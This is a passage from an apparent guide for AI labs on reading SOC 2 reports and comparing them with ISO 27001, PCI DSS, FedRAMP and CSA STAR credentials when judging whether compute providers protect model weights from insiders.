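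Some auditors now use software to check every record instead of a sample. This avoids missing records that a sample would leave out, but the colluding administrators still pass and the maintenance login is still missing from the list. A lab worried about provider insiders would benefit more if the auditor obtained a complete list of accounts that can reach the machines and checked what each one can do alone. That would provide evidence about whether a route exists, which is closer to what the lab wants to know than a count of properly approved requests. An auditor can do this within a SOC 2 examination if the provider's description includes the relevant controls.

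### Exceptions and opinions

When a test shows that a control did not operate as described, the auditor records an exception. The auditor investigates the cause, may test more cases, and considers whether another control covered the gap. One exception in a sample of 25 is a 4% failure rate, but the control's true failure rate could be much higher. A control that fails 15% of the time would produce at most one exception in about 9% of such samples.

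The auditor then weighs the exceptions together and gives one of four opinions:

- **Unqualified:** the description and controls meet the criteria in all material respects.
- **Qualified:** they do, except for a particular problem or a particular part that the auditor could not examine properly.
- **Adverse:** the problems are so serious and widespread that the description or the controls don't meet the criteria.
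- **Disclaimer:** the auditor could not get enough evidence to give an opinion.

An "unqualified" report is the favorable kind, though the name confuses outsiders, and it can still contain exceptions. For example, the auditor may have found five late account removals and decided that they did not matter much to the system as a whole. That decision may be right for the provider's thousands of customers but wrong for a lab if one of the accounts belonged to a technician who worked on the lab's servers.

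An unqualified opinion gives "reasonable assurance," which means a high level of confidence but not certainty, and has no percentage attached to it in the standards. In a SOC 2 report, the controls are supposed to give the provider reasonable assurance of keeping its commitments, and the auditor seeks reasonable assurance that the controls did so. Neither assurance guarantees that nobody stole anything, and the auditor does not estimate the chance that a given attacker would fail.

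### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Service organizations hire their own SOC 2 auditors (KSM, 2023) and normally pay them too. An auditor who gives too many qualified opinions may therefore lose clients to a less strict competitor. Much of the harm from a poor examination falls on the lab, which has no say in choosing the auditor unless it negotiates that right.

The profession has some safeguards. Auditors must be independent of the company they examine, so they can't own shares in it or run the controls they test, although the company can pay them for the audit. Other accountants also inspect a selection of each firm's work in peer reviews. CertPro, a compliance company, reports that AICPA guidance encourages reviewers to look at several SOC 2 engagements when a firm performs many of them. Reviewers should also examine how the firm uses templates and automated processes, to see whether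 its auditors still exercise professional judgment.

Peer review comes after the fact and covers only some engagements, so it is a weak check on any particular report. *The Compliance Atlas* notes that SOC 2 has no regulator and that the pressure on companies comes from their customers' purchasing departments. In practice, customers have to notice poor work themselves, including extreme cases such as Delve, where auditors allegedly approved reports without the evidence. A lab can at least ask which firm did the examination, whether that firm has examined large data centers before, and what its last peer review concluded.

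### How to read the report

A lab should read the scope of an auditor's report before the opinion. Suppose a lab keeps weights in two of a provider's data halls and receives a Type 2 report for the year to September 30. If the report's list of sites includes only the first hall, the report gives the lab no evidence about the second, however good the opinion is. The lab should also check the name of the service, the categories, the dates, the companies that the provider relies on and the commitments. It should confirm that the report covers the particular machines it rents, because a report on a general cloud service may not cover the same company's bare-metal servers.

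The opinion comes next, in the auditor's letter. If the opinion is qualified, the words after "except for" identify the problem. A qualification about backups may not matter to a lab worried about theft, since it has its own copies of the weights, but one about administrator access does.

The exceptions are usually in long tables toward the back, which list each control beside the auditor's test and the result. How much "No exceptions noted" is worth depends on the test. For two-person approval, a clean result is weak evidence if the auditor read the policy and interviewed a manager, but much stronger if the auditor drew 60 requests from a complete list and compared each with the login records, within the limits of the arithmetic above. If a control had no occasion to operate during the period, the auditor could not test its operation.

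Management's responses to the exceptions come last. They often appear in a part of the report that the opinion doesn't cover, so they may be only the provider's unverified claims. In a typical response to late account removals, management might blame a delay in the personnel department and promise more training. The lab should ask whether anyone used those accounts after the owners left, how the provider checked, and whether the same exception appeared the year before.

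When a lab publishes a claim that cites its provider's SOC 2 report, most readers cannot check the report's scope or exceptions. The *Comparison* explains that a SOC 2 report is restricted to the provider and others who know enough about the system, such as customers, prospective customers and regulators. Nexurion adds that there is no public registry of reports.

### The 2026 draft criteria

Auditors currently use the 2017 criteria with the 2022 points of focus. The AICPA announced a proposed replacement on October 28, 2026, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. Umesh (2026) reports in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* that it would combine overlapping criteria, drop some that auditors no longer need and add requirements in areas that deserve more attention. Comments are open until January 15, 2027, and the audit firm Schellman warned in November that the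 details may change. If the AICPA approves the draft, the new criteria will apply to engagements that start on or after December 31, 2027, and companies may adopt them earlier. Labs will probably be reading reports under the old criteria well into 2028.

The draft adds points of focus on AI. Umesh says they cover how companies govern and monitor their models, attacks that use manipulated prompts or corrupted data, how companies handle training data and disclose AI-generated output, and the risks of automated decisions. Umesh does not list theft of model weights or access by a compute provider's staff. Most of the topics concern how a model behaves or what it learns from, so they matter more to a company that offers an AI product than to one that secures the servers.

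Automated decision-making is the most likely exception. KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting* says that companies increasingly use AI in operating their controls. If a provider lets an AI system approve requests for access to its machines, an auditor could use a point of focus on automated decisions to ask who checks those approvals. The general criteria on physical and electronic access would still apply to weights, as they do to other sensitive information. But unless the AICPA changes how points of focus work, a provider could meet the new criteria without having a control for each point of focus.

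A second draft may matter more to labs. CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026) reported that in November the AICPA also proposed changes to the criteria for describing a company's system. Requiring providers to describe every way their staff can reach a customer's running machines would help labs even if the security criteria stayed the same. The auditor would then have to check whether that description was complete. Labs and their providers can still ask for this requirement while the AICPA revises the rules.

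## Following the chain of subcontractors and keeping evidence current

A SOC 2 report covers one company's system, but several companies may protect the same model weights. Suppose a lab rents machines from a specialist cloud provider. The provider owns the machines but rents the data hall from a building operator, which hires a guard firm to staff the doors. The lab has a contract only with the cloud provider and may not know the guard firm's name, even though the firm's employees can physically reach the machines.

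The example is invented, but such arrangements are common. A June 2026 audit report on IBM's cloud covers 51 data centers and lists an outside facility manager for every one. A building operator can also be another operator's tenant. Flexential runs 39 data centers in the United States but houses its European cloud equipment with Equinix, according to Flexential's *Independent Service Auditor's SOC 3 Report*. (A SOC 3 report is a short public version of a SOC 2 report that leaves out the auditor's individual tests.)

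In the example, the cloud provider and the building operator each have a Type 2 report, in which an auditor tests whether controls worked over a period. The guard firm has no report.

### The carve-out and inclusive methods

The building operator is a subservice organization of the cloud provider, because the provider can't keep its security promises unless the operator does its part. A firm that sells office chairs to the provider is only a vendor. The provider must disclose that it relies on a subservice organization, whichever of the two methods its report uses.

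Under the carve-out method, the auditor does not test the operator's controls. According to the accounting firm Schneider Downs, the cloud provider's description must explain what the operator does, what kinds of controls the cloud provider expects it to have, and how the cloud provider monitors them. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025) uses this method. METR, a nonprofit that assesses catastrophic risks from AI models, hosts its testing platform on AWS. Its auditor did not evaluate AWS's controls and concluded that METR's controls were suitably designed if AWS applied the controls METR assumed.

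Under the inclusive method, the auditor's opinion covers the operator's controls as well. The operator helps to describe them, signs its own assertion and lets the auditor collect evidence. A lab should still ask whether the auditor went to the building. PCAOB's *AI 18*, an interpretation of financial auditing rules from the American regulator of company auditors, allows two approaches. The auditor can examine the subservice organization directly or test how the audited company supervises it. (The "AI" in the title stands for "auditing interpretation.")

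Most companies choose the carve-out method. Schellman's *Which SOC Method Should You Use?* (2022) explains that a subservice organization usually doesn't want the trouble and expense of joining a customer's audit, and probably has its own report. According to Compass IT Compliance's *Subservice Organizations in SOC Reports*, AWS, Azure and Google Cloud will not take part in a customer's examination, which is reasonable because they would otherwise have to host auditors for thousands of customers. Companies that choose the inclusive method usually do so because the subservice organization is small and has no report. The guard firm fits that description, and one report can use different methods for different subservice organizations.

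The carve-out method leaves the lab to find the second report. The lab can get the cloud's report as a customer. CoreWeave, a specialist AI cloud, has a *Compliance programs* page that directs customers to a portal where they can request evidence. But the lab is not the building operator's customer, and SOC 2 reports are restricted documents, so the lab may need the cloud to arrange access. The lab also needs to know who the operator is. Compass says that the description must name the operator, but the auditor's letter may not. In the *CDCK 2026 Type 2 SOC 2 Final Report* (2026) from Discourse, which hosts online forums, the auditor's letter refers to "various subservice organizations for data center and cloud hosting services."

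Sometimes a public report doesn't make clear whether the auditor tested subcontractors' work. The auditor's letter on IBM's cloud mentions no subservice organizations and no carve-out, even though outside companies manage all 51 facilities. The auditor may have tested those companies' work directly, or IBM may have decided that its own controls were enough without theirs. To find out, a customer would need to ask IBM or read the full SOC 2 report.

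The AICPA also has a company-wide cybersecurity examination, which does not allow a company to leave out its subcontractors. Management is responsible for every control in its security program, including those that third parties perform, according to a comparison that the Department of Labor (2022) published. A lab could ask for this examination, but it would still have to check how closely the auditor looked at the building the lab uses.

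### What the cloud must still check

The cloud provider remains responsible for an operator it carves out of its SOC 2 report. The AICPA's SOC 2 guide, as quoted by the audit firm Linford & Co, requires management to monitor a subservice organization's controls whether the report includes them or carves them out. The provider's auditor then judges whether that monitoring is appropriate.

In practice, monitoring mostly means reading the operator's audit report. Wolf & Company's *Practical Steps for Monitoring Subservice Organizations* recommends that a company review its critical subservice organizations every year and record how it handles each control that their reports assign to it. If the documents are insufficient, the company can send a questionnaire or visit. Wolf & Company suggests visiting data centers in particular, because written reports may not fully cover their physical security.

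The cloud's auditor might test this monitoring by inspecting a signed review of the operator's report. The signed review is weak evidence that guards checked badges, and the employee who signed it may not have read the report carefully. Archibald and Ditto (2023) write in *Subservice Organization Management* that many organizations simply file such reports away. Even professional auditors, whose job includes reading these reports, have done something similar. According to the Center for Audit Quality's *B/D Alert #5* (2017), inspectors found that some auditors of American securities brokers had obtained a service company's report without evaluating it, and others had no evidence that necessary controls worked at subservice organizations. These findings come from financial audits nearly a decade ago.

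A cloud provider can also have a clean audit report when its data center operator has a bad one. Wolf & Company explains that an adverse finding about a subservice organization doesn't automatically carry over to the report of the company that uses it. The auditor considers whether that company noticed the problem and dealt with it appropriately. A response that is adequate for the cloud provider's ordinary customers may not be enough for a lab with frontier model weights in the data center, so the lab needs to read both reports.

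### Complementary controls

A company that depends on others can only promise security on the assumption that they do their part. Its report lists these assumptions as complementary controls, and there are two kinds:

- **Controls at the customer.** The cloud might assume that the lab cancels the logins of employees who leave. Accountants call these complementary user entity controls, or CUECs.
- **Controls at the subservice organization.** The cloud might assume that the building operator keeps strangers out of the hall. These are complementary subservice organization controls, or CSOCs, and they appear when the report uses the carve-out method.

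The auditor whose report lists these controls doesn't test them. Flexential's auditor wrote that Flexential needed both kinds of controls to meet its commitments, and that the examination had not evaluated them.

Readers should be able to match each complementary control to a tested control in another company's records. Compass warns that many reports describe these controls too vaguely to make that possible. For example, "The operator is responsible for physical security" could refer to fences, guards, cameras or cage locks. A more useful version would be "The operator admits only people on the cloud's current access list, and records each entry."

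A clear list can also be incomplete. METR's report assumes only two controls at AWS: physical security at the data centers and the destruction of physical assets. It lists no control over what AWS administrators can do electronically, although METR's platform runs largely on AWS. AWS's own report may cover such controls well, but a reader guided by METR's list would not know to look for them.

### Tracing four controls through the reports

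The lab can check its own chain by following each control from one company to the next. In the example, the reports might contain the following:

| Control | Cloud's report | Building operator's report | Guard firm (no report) | Evidence the lab has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor access | Tests the cloud's access list; assumes the operator enforces it | Tests entries against tenants' lists | Guards check badges at the door | Both reports |
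| Disk destruction | Tests destruction records | Leaves it to tenants | No role | Cloud's report |
| Management-network access | Tests cloud employees' accounts; assumes customers control their own | Leaves it to tenants | No role | Cloud's report, plus the lab's own checks |
| Staff vetting | Tests checks on cloud employees; assumes the operator vets everyone else in the building | Tests checks on the operator's employees; assumes the guard firm vets its guards | Contract leaves background checks to the operator | None for the guards |

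Visitor access depends on the cloud and the operator keeping the same list. If the cloud takes two weeks to tell the operator that an engineer has left, the guards will keep admitting that person, and the operator's auditor will find that every entry matched the list. To catch the delay, the cloud's auditor would have to test how quickly the cloud sends updates, so the lab should look for that test.

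Disk destruction is simpler because the cloud provider owns the drives and destroys them itself. The lab needs only the provider's report, but it should check that the auditor started from an inventory of drives. An auditor who starts from the destruction records would miss a drive that someone took instead of destroying.

The cloud provider uses the management network to maintain servers remotely. IBM's version reaches each server regardless of its operating system, so the lab's login rules on that system don't restrict access through the network. The provider's auditor tests the accounts of the provider's employees. If the lab's engineers can also use the network, the auditor probably assumes in the report that the lab manages their accounts, so someone at the lab has to know about this responsibility and carry it out.

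Nobody vets the guards, because the cloud provider assumes the operator does it, the operator assumes the guard firm does it, and the guard firm's contract makes the operator responsible. Both auditors could do careful work and still issue favorable opinions, because each tested only the employees of the company that hired it and correctly listed the vetting of everyone else as an assumption. This is a serious gap for a lab worried about provider insiders, since a thief could take a job as a guard without passing a background check.

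The operator could fix this by vetting the guards itself and having its auditor test those checks. It could also cover the guard firm in its report under the inclusive method. If neither is possible, the cloud provider could rely less on the vetting, for example by requiring one of its own employees to accompany any guard who enters the hall.

If the operator had classed the guard firm as an ordinary vendor, its report might not mention the firm at all, and the gap would be harder to find. Compass says that incomplete or inaccurate treatment of subservice organizations is among the most common problems it finds when it prepares companies for an audit. Under the PCAOB's interpretation, omitting a significant subservice organization can be grounds for a qualified or adverse opinion, but the auditor would have to notice the omission.

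### How old the evidence gets

Even a complete chain of reports describes the past. Suppose the cloud provider's report covers the year to September 30, 2026, and reaches the lab in mid-November. That delay is fairly typical. IBM's auditor signed seven weeks after the period ended, and Flexential's signed after five and a half weeks. METR's auditor signed four and a half months after the single date its report covers.

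When the report arrives, its most recent evidence is already six and a half weeks old. The lab relies on the report until the next one arrives in mid-November 2027, when that evidence will be thirteen and a half months old. If the auditor checked a setting only once, in October 2025, the lab would then be relying on a check from 25 months earlier.

The building operator adds its own delay. Suppose its report follows the calendar year and arrives in mid-March.

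| Date | Cloud's evidence ends | Age | Operator's evidence ends | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-November 2026, when the cloud's report arrives | September 30, 2026 | 1½ months | December 31, 2025 | 10½ months |
| Mid-March 2027, just before the operator's next report | September 30, 2026 | 5½ months | December 31, 2025 | 14½ months |
| Mid-March 2027, just after it | September 30, 2026 | 5½ months | December 31, 2026 | 2½ months |
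| Mid-November 2027, just before the cloud's next report | September 30, 2026 | 13½ months | December 31, 2026 | 10½ months |

When the cloud's report arrives in November 2026, the two reports overlap for only three months, October to December 2025. For the other nine months of the cloud's period, the lab has evidence that the cloud kept its access list up to date, but it has to wait until March 2027 for evidence of whether the guards followed the list.

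If both companies reported on the year to September 30, the lab could read about the same twelve months at about the same time. It would help more if the cloud provider issued a report every six months, each covering the previous year, because its evidence would then never be more than about seven and a half months old. However, the cloud provider would have to pay for more audit work, and its other customers may see no need for it.

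### Gap letters

Providers often offer a gap letter, also called a bridge letter, to cover the time since their last report's period ended. In it, management states whether its controls have changed significantly since then. Foster-Key and Behl, in *How bridge letters help mind the gap between audit periods*, stress that auditors do not prepare, sign or check these letters. The letter contains no new tests, so it is only an assurance from the company that the lab is trying to verify.

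Gap letters also usually cover only short periods. There is no formal limit, but Foster-Key and Behl say an auditor generally wouldn't want to rely on one that covers more than three months. Linford & Co's *What Are Bridge (aka Gap) Letters* also describes three months as typical, and suggests that a company whose customers need longer coverage should reconsider its audit period. In the example, a three-month letter would extend the cloud's assurances to December 31, 2026. The lab would then wait ten and a half months for the next report.

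The lab may not be able to get a bridge letter. According to Salesforce's *SOC 1 Bridge (Gap) Letter* page, the company issues these letters quarterly, does not write them for individual customers, and offers them only for its SOC 1 report, which concerns customers' financial reporting. Letters suit financial reporting because a customer's accounting year often ends a few months after the provider's audit period, and the customer's auditor needs something to cover those months. A lab has no comparable end date, because someone could steal the weights on any day.

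A gap letter still has some use because an executive has to sign it and may ask a few questions first. A refusal to sign could also be a warning.

### Notices and annual review

Between reports, the lab learns most from prompt notice of changes. A general promise to report "material changes" lets the cloud provider decide what matters to the lab. The lab should name the events it wants to hear about, such as a new building operator or guard firm, a new way to reach the management network, a change of auditor, or a break-in.

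Audit reports are too slow to alert a lab to new incidents. SOC 2 descriptions for periods ending after December 15, 2018 must disclose certain system incidents, according to Plante Moran's *AICPA releases new guidelines for SOC 2 reports* (2019). These disclosures help a lab judge a provider's record, but an incident in October 2026 falls into the cloud's next audit period, so the lab might first read about it in November 2027.

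Incident notices also have to pass up the chain. Suppose each contract gives a company 72 hours to tell its customer about an incident. If a guard is caught copying a drive, the guard firm can take three days to tell the operator, the operator three more to tell the cloud, and the cloud another three to tell the lab. The lab could wait nine days for the news even though every company met its deadline. It could shorten the delay by having the cloud require the operator to notify the cloud and the lab at the same time.

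Once a year, the lab should again list every company in the chain, get their latest reports, trace the complementary controls, and compare the result with the previous year's. It should also check that it is performing the controls those reports assign to it. The inspectors in the Center for Audit Quality's alert found auditors who had never tested whether the customer was performing the controls that a report assigned to it. A lab could easily make the same mistake if one team reads the reports and another manages the accounts.

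### When a new site opens mid-period

AI clouds open new data halls quickly, and a lab may want to use one immediately. Suppose a cloud opens a hall on March 1, 2026, and the lab moves weights into it that day. The cloud may leave the hall out of its audit report for the year to September 30, 2026. If the next report includes it, the lab gets its first audit evidence about the hall in mid-November 2027, more than twenty months after the weights arrived.

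The cloud may instead include the hall in the first report. The auditor then has only seven months of records from it and may test very few of them. If the cloud has 50 other halls, each handling as many access requests a month as the new one, the new hall would account for 7 of every 607 requests in the year, or about 1.2%. A random sample of 25 would contain no request from the new hall about 75% of the time. Auditors can choose sites deliberately, and often should for physical controls, so the lab should ask whether they visited this one.

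The lab also has to check that the building operator's report covers the hall it uses. Digital Realty's *SOC 2 Report* for 2023 names 18 data centers in Düsseldorf and Frankfurt and recommends that customers confirm which site serves them. Sites covered by the same auditor's opinion can have different controls. Three of Flexential's 39 data centers had staff on site only on weekdays from eight to five and were monitored remotely at other times. A report may also cover a hall only in part. IBM's report covers the physical security of two data centers used for federal customers but not the separate system that manages the federal services there.

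A gap letter is a poor substitute for testing a new hall. Foster-Key and Behl advise against using one after significant changes to controls, and a new hall with a new landlord and new guards would probably count as a significant change. The lab could ask for a Type 1 report when the hall opens and then a Type 2 report on its first three months. With the same delay as before, the second report would arrive in mid-July 2026. Until then, the lab could send someone to inspect the hall, if the cloud provider and the operator agree, or keep its most valuable weights elsewhere.

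### Signs that the chain is broken

Any of the following should lead the lab to ask more questions before it relies on the reports:

- A company that can reach the machines, including a guard or maintenance firm, appears in no report.
- The building that holds the weights is missing from the cloud's list of sites or from the operator's.
- A complementary control has no matching test in the next company's report, or its wording is too vague to match with anything.
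- The last company in the chain has no report, and nobody has visited it or tested its work.
- A contract hands a control back to a company whose report assigns it to someone else.
- The lab can't name the person who performs each control that the cloud's report expects of its customers.
- The cloud can't produce its own review of the operator's latest report, or the review doesn't mention an exception that the report contains.
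- The reports overlap for only part of the year, and nobody has looked at the remaining months.
- A gap letter covers more than three months, or the cloud has changed its building, guards or management network since the last report.
- The lab learned about a new site or subcontractor from the news.

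## Choosing among certificates, government authorizations and audit reports

A large compute provider can usually offer a lab credentials besides its SOC 2 report. It may hold a certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, or a report under PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's security standard. It may have a certification from FedRAMP, the program that vets cloud services for American federal agencies. It may also appear in STAR, a public registry run by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry nonprofit.

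These credentials involve different kinds of assessment. For example, an ISO 27001 auditor checks whether the provider has assessed the risk of someone misusing the door to a data hall, chosen a response and checked that it works. A provider that decided against cameras can still pass if it can justify the decision. PCI DSS is more specific. It requires the provider to record who enters, using cameras or an electronic access system, and to keep the records for at least three months. FedRAMP also has door controls, but a federal official then reviews the results and decides whether their agency can accept the remaining risk.

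A management-system certificate such as ISO 27001 is evidence that a company runs a process for handling risk. An assessment against a prescriptive standard such as PCI DSS is evidence that listed measures were in place. Under a government authorization, someone is also accountable for the decision to rely on those measures.

| Regime | Who writes the requirements | Who approves the assessor | How often the assessor tests | What a lab can usually read |
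|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies | A national accreditation body | Yearly, with a full audit every three years | The certificate and its scope |
| PCI DSS | A council that the card companies founded | The same council | Yearly, plus outside scans every three months | A signed summary of the result |
| FedRAMP | FedRAMP, using controls from NIST, the American standards agency | A private accreditation body and FedRAMP | Yearly, except in the entry class | A public list of covered services, and more if the provider agrees |
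| STAR | Cloud Security Alliance | Nobody for self-assessments; otherwise mostly the bodies behind ISO or SOC 2 audits | Depends on the level | The public registry entry |

Wherever there is an assessor, the provider chooses and pays it.

### ISO/IEC 27001

The ISO standard specifies how a company should manage security but leaves most of the specific measures to the company. The company defines which parts of its business are in scope, assesses the risks there, decides how to treat them, and audits itself. It also compares its controls with the 93 listed in an annex, and records in a "statement of applicability" which of those it uses and why it left out the rest.

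A certification body first reviews the company's documents, then uses interviews, site visits and samples of records to examine how the company works in practice. The company must fix any serious failure (a "major nonconformity") before it can get a certificate. The certificate lasts three years, with shorter annual audits in between. If a certified company leaves a major nonconformity unfixed, the certification body can suspend the certificate and then withdraw it. A customer can ask the certification body whether a certificate is still valid, but doesn't normally see what the auditors found.

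The provider decides how much risk is acceptable, which makes the certificate weaker evidence for a lab. If a provider records that theft by its own executives is very unlikely and accepts the risk, the auditor would check that the provider followed its method and that the right manager signed, but not whether a lab with frontier weights in the building would have accepted the same risk. The statement of applicability is therefore more useful to the lab than the certificate, and the provider's written assessment of insider risk would be more useful still, if the provider will share it. The lab should also read the certificate's scope line, since a certificate can cover a head office and its engineers without covering a particular data hall.

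### PCI DSS

Card companies lose money when thieves copy card numbers, so five of them founded the PCI Security Standards Council in 2006 to write a common standard. The standard is unusually specific. Companies must install critical security patches within a month, keep logs for a year and commission simulated attacks at least yearly. The assessor records whether each measure is in place. Since version 4.0, a company may meet many of the requirements with a measure of its own design, and the assessor must then devise a test for it.

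The provider gives its customers a signed attestation of compliance and normally keeps the full report to itself. It must also tell customers who ask which requirements it handles and which it leaves to them, which helps them trace complementary controls. If a measure is missing, the provider reports that it does not comply and sets a date for the fix. The card companies and their banks, not the Council, punish the provider through fines or by refusing to do business with it.

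A PCI DSS assessment covers systems that handle card data or could affect its security. A hall of AI chips may hold no card numbers, in which case the report provides no evidence about that hall. If the provider also hosts payment companies there, the report's findings on doors and cameras are among the clearest a lab can get.

However, exact minimums can discourage providers from promising more. FedRAMP found that almost no cloud providers tried to exceed the values it had set for its controls. If FedRAMP required a task every 30 days, providers promised the government every 30 days, even if they might do the same task daily for commercial customers. FedRAMP is now removing most of these values and expects providers to set their own. A lab will learn more from the providers' values, but will have to judge for itself whether they are good enough.

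### What FedRAMP assessors test

FedRAMP replaced much of its rulebook in June 2026 (*Propelling Change*, 2026). It now issues "certifications" in four classes. Classes B, C and D correspond roughly to the old Low, Moderate and High levels, but FedRAMP warns that a class indicates how thoroughly a product was assessed, not how secure it is.

FedRAMP's Class A certification is for providers new to the program, and a lab could easily overrate it. Under the 2026 rules, a provider can qualify with a SOC 2 Type 2 report from the past 12 months and an explanation of how it meets seven of FedRAMP's own security indicators. An independent check of that explanation is optional. A lab that already has the provider's SOC 2 report may learn little from a Class A certification.

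For the other classes, an independent assessor must examine the service at least once a year. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) separates whether a security measure exists from whether it works, a distinction that SOC 2 reports often blur. If a provider documents that a firewall blocks certain traffic, the assessor must verify that the firewall rules exist and then validate that the traffic is being blocked. The assessor must examine the measures themselves, including code where appropriate, and not only documents and screenshots. Providers may still use samples but must explain them.

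How much the assessor tests each year depends on the type of certification. Most existing certifications use Rev5, the older type, which takes its controls from a NIST catalog. The assessor tests a listed set of controls every year and must test all the others within three years. Physical access is on the yearly list for Classes B, C and D. Classes C and D also require yearly red-team exercises, in which testers play the attacker. Only the Class D list includes handling of insider threats, monitoring of privileged users, and comparison of computer logs with physical monitoring.

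None of the yearly lists contains a control from NIST's personnel security family, which includes staff screening. A provider could therefore go almost three years between independent checks of how it vets its staff. A lab worried about insiders at the provider should ask when the assessor last tested screening.

These testing rules are also new. Existing certifications switch to them at their first independent assessment after January 1, 2027, so a certificate a lab reads today is probably based on older testing practices.

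### What a lab can read, and what happens after a failure

FedRAMP's *Certification Data Sharing* (2026) requires providers to name their current assessor and publish a list of covered services detailed enough for a customer to tell which services are included. The lab can check both before it contacts anyone. According to FedRAMP's 2026 change log, its public Marketplace has listed the outside resources each service relies on since November 2, and shows which of them have their own certification. This helps a lab map a chain of subcontractors, but the listing covers information resources, so a guard firm is unlikely to appear in it.

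The detailed evidence is in the certification package. Agencies get access to it, although a provider can refuse an agency. FedRAMP treats a refusal as a business decision and asks only that the provider report it. The provider also decides whether anyone else gets access, and FedRAMP's older repository requires a .gov or .mil email address. A lab therefore has to negotiate for the package, and a large customer will probably have more success than a small one.

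FedRAMP makes failures more visible than the other regimes do. In July 2026, it tested whether providers answered urgent messages. FedRAMP (2026) reported that 652 services responded and ten did not. It named the ten, which included products from Accenture and Forcepoint, and marked them as "in remediation". Their providers had about two weeks to submit a plan or lose their certification. Some other providers answered late. FedRAMP did not publicly name those that sent a plan in time, but it told all the agencies about them.

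The test covered email rather than security, so the case mainly shows that FedRAMP will act in public. FedRAMP also gives providers time on more serious matters. New rules on finding and fixing vulnerabilities apply from December 7, 2026, according to *Time for a Change*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Providers that miss that date can keep their certification under a corrective plan until March 7, 2027. A lab should therefore check the provider's Marketplace page for a corrective plan as well as the certification.

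### The official who accepts the risk

FedRAMP's 2026 rules for agencies require each agency to complete its own authorization to operate before using a cloud service, even if the service has a FedRAMP certification. The agency's process ends with a senior official signing a letter. FedRAMP changed its own term from "authorization" to "certification" partly to clear up confusion between the two steps, which had similar names for years. Under the Department of Veterans Affairs' *FedRAMP and Cloud Procurement Clarification Memo* (2026), a cloud service likewise needs the department's own security authorization before it goes into operation, whatever its FedRAMP status when the department bought it.

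The official's signature is valuable because someone with authority has to weigh the evidence for a particular use and can withdraw approval later. However, officials at different agencies usually work from the same package, so signatures from ten agencies don't represent ten separate examinations. FedRAMP's rules also bar an agency from demanding more than FedRAMP requires unless the agency's head, or a delegate, finds a demonstrable need.

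The official also decides only whether the risk to the agency's information is acceptable. An agency that sends unclassified documents to a chatbot may reasonably accept a small chance that a technician could read the machine's memory. The same technician could copy the model's weights, which would be a much bigger loss for the lab, and no official has accepted that risk on the lab's behalf. A lab could adopt the useful part of this system by having a named executive sign a decision for each provider that states what evidence the executive saw and which attackers that evidence doesn't cover.

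### FedRAMP's move to automated evidence

FedRAMP describes its Rev5 assessments as point-in-time reviews based mainly on paperwork. Rev5's replacement, 20x, uses "Key Security Indicators" that software can check repeatedly. The provider must have at least two automated ways to check each indicator for Class C, and at least four for Class D. For example, one program might check all administrator accounts every hour for a missing second login factor, while another tries to log in without one. An independent assessor still reviews every indicator once a year.

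The 2026 rules also require providers to keep their evidence current. Providers must issue a status report every quarter and give notice of significant changes, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), another law firm's summary. A provider that applies for certification must have checked its own package within the previous seven days, and its independent assessment must normally be less than three months old.

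In late 2026, 20x was open to ordinary applicants but had few results. FedRAMP (2026) ran a trial at the Moderate level from November 2025 to March 2026 and received 14 qualifying submissions. It opened Class A applications on August 3 and Classes B and C on August 31. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reported in November that Perplexity's service was the first to earn Class C under the full rules. Perplexity sells AI search, so its certification is a poor guide to how 20x will work for a company that rents out data halls.

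Class D, the most demanding, is still at the trial stage. FedRAMP planned to take applications from December 1 to 4, 2026 and expects draft packages on February 17, 2027. *FedRAMP 20x* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a guide from a company that sells compliance software, suggests that Rev5 may still suit providers that run their own infrastructure. Many compute providers do, but they will have to move off Rev5 eventually because FedRAMP stops accepting new Rev5 applications on June 11, 2027.

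Like the software that some SOC 2 auditors use to check every record, these automated checks are better at catching mistakes than at catching malicious insiders. The provider also writes and runs the checks, so an administrator who can edit one could hide a change from it. A lab should ask who can edit the checks and whether a different team keeps the results.

### STAR and the AI controls matrix

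STAR's one big advantage over the other regimes is that anyone can read its registry. At Level 1, a provider answers the Cloud Security Alliance's questionnaire and posts the answers, which no outsider checks against the provider's machines. At Level 2, an assessor tests the Alliance's general cloud controls during an ISO 27001 or SOC 2 examination. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditors Guidance Document STAR Certification* (2023) gives certification bodies instructions for the ISO version.

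A separate track for AI is based on a matrix of 247 control objectives in 18 areas, with a 320-question form, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance into Assessment Framework* (2026). The Cloud Security Alliance has written auditing guidelines for the matrix. When it put them out for comment, its *Publication Peer Review* described the steps as neither exhaustive nor prescriptive, so two auditors could follow them and test quite different things.

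Level 2 on this track provides less assurance than its name suggests, because neither of its two requirements obliges anyone to test the matrix's controls in a data hall. The Cloud Security Alliance requires a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard for AI, and a questionnaire that has passed an automated scoring system. The certificate comes from an outside auditor but covers how the company manages AI, and the scoring system grades written answers.

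The guidelines have separate versions for cloud providers and for companies that develop models. Google and Amazon are both, so a lab should check that the answers cover hosting, since answers about how Google trains its own models would be of little use. The questionnaire works best as a source of written statements that the lab can compare with a SOC 2 report and then ask about.

### Who would notice a lenient assessor

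Assessors under these regimes have the same incentive as SOC 2 auditors to keep the provider happy. FedRAMP (2026) decided not to collect or publish assessors' prices, so customers can't see whether a provider chose the cheapest assessor. The regimes differ in who might catch a lenient assessor and what they can do about it.

FedRAMP has the most explicit safeguards. Its 2026 rules for assessors require the accreditation body A2LA to review each assessor every year and reassess it fully every two years. An assessor normally can't examine a service within two years of consulting on it, and FedRAMP permanently excludes any assessor whose recognition it has revoked twice. FedRAMP also receives the assessment packages itself, so it can compare one assessor's work with another's. One weakness is that assessors may advise a provider during the assessment if this is unlikely to compromise their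 objectivity, and the people making that judgment have an interest in keeping the client satisfied.

The PCI Council reviews samples of its assessors' work and can put a firm on notice or remove it. The companies behind the Council also bear some of the losses from card fraud, which gives them a financial reason to care about bad assessments. ISO certification bodies answer to accreditation bodies, which watch some audits in person but collect their fees from the certification bodies they oversee. Some certificates come from unaccredited bodies, and a lab should reject those.

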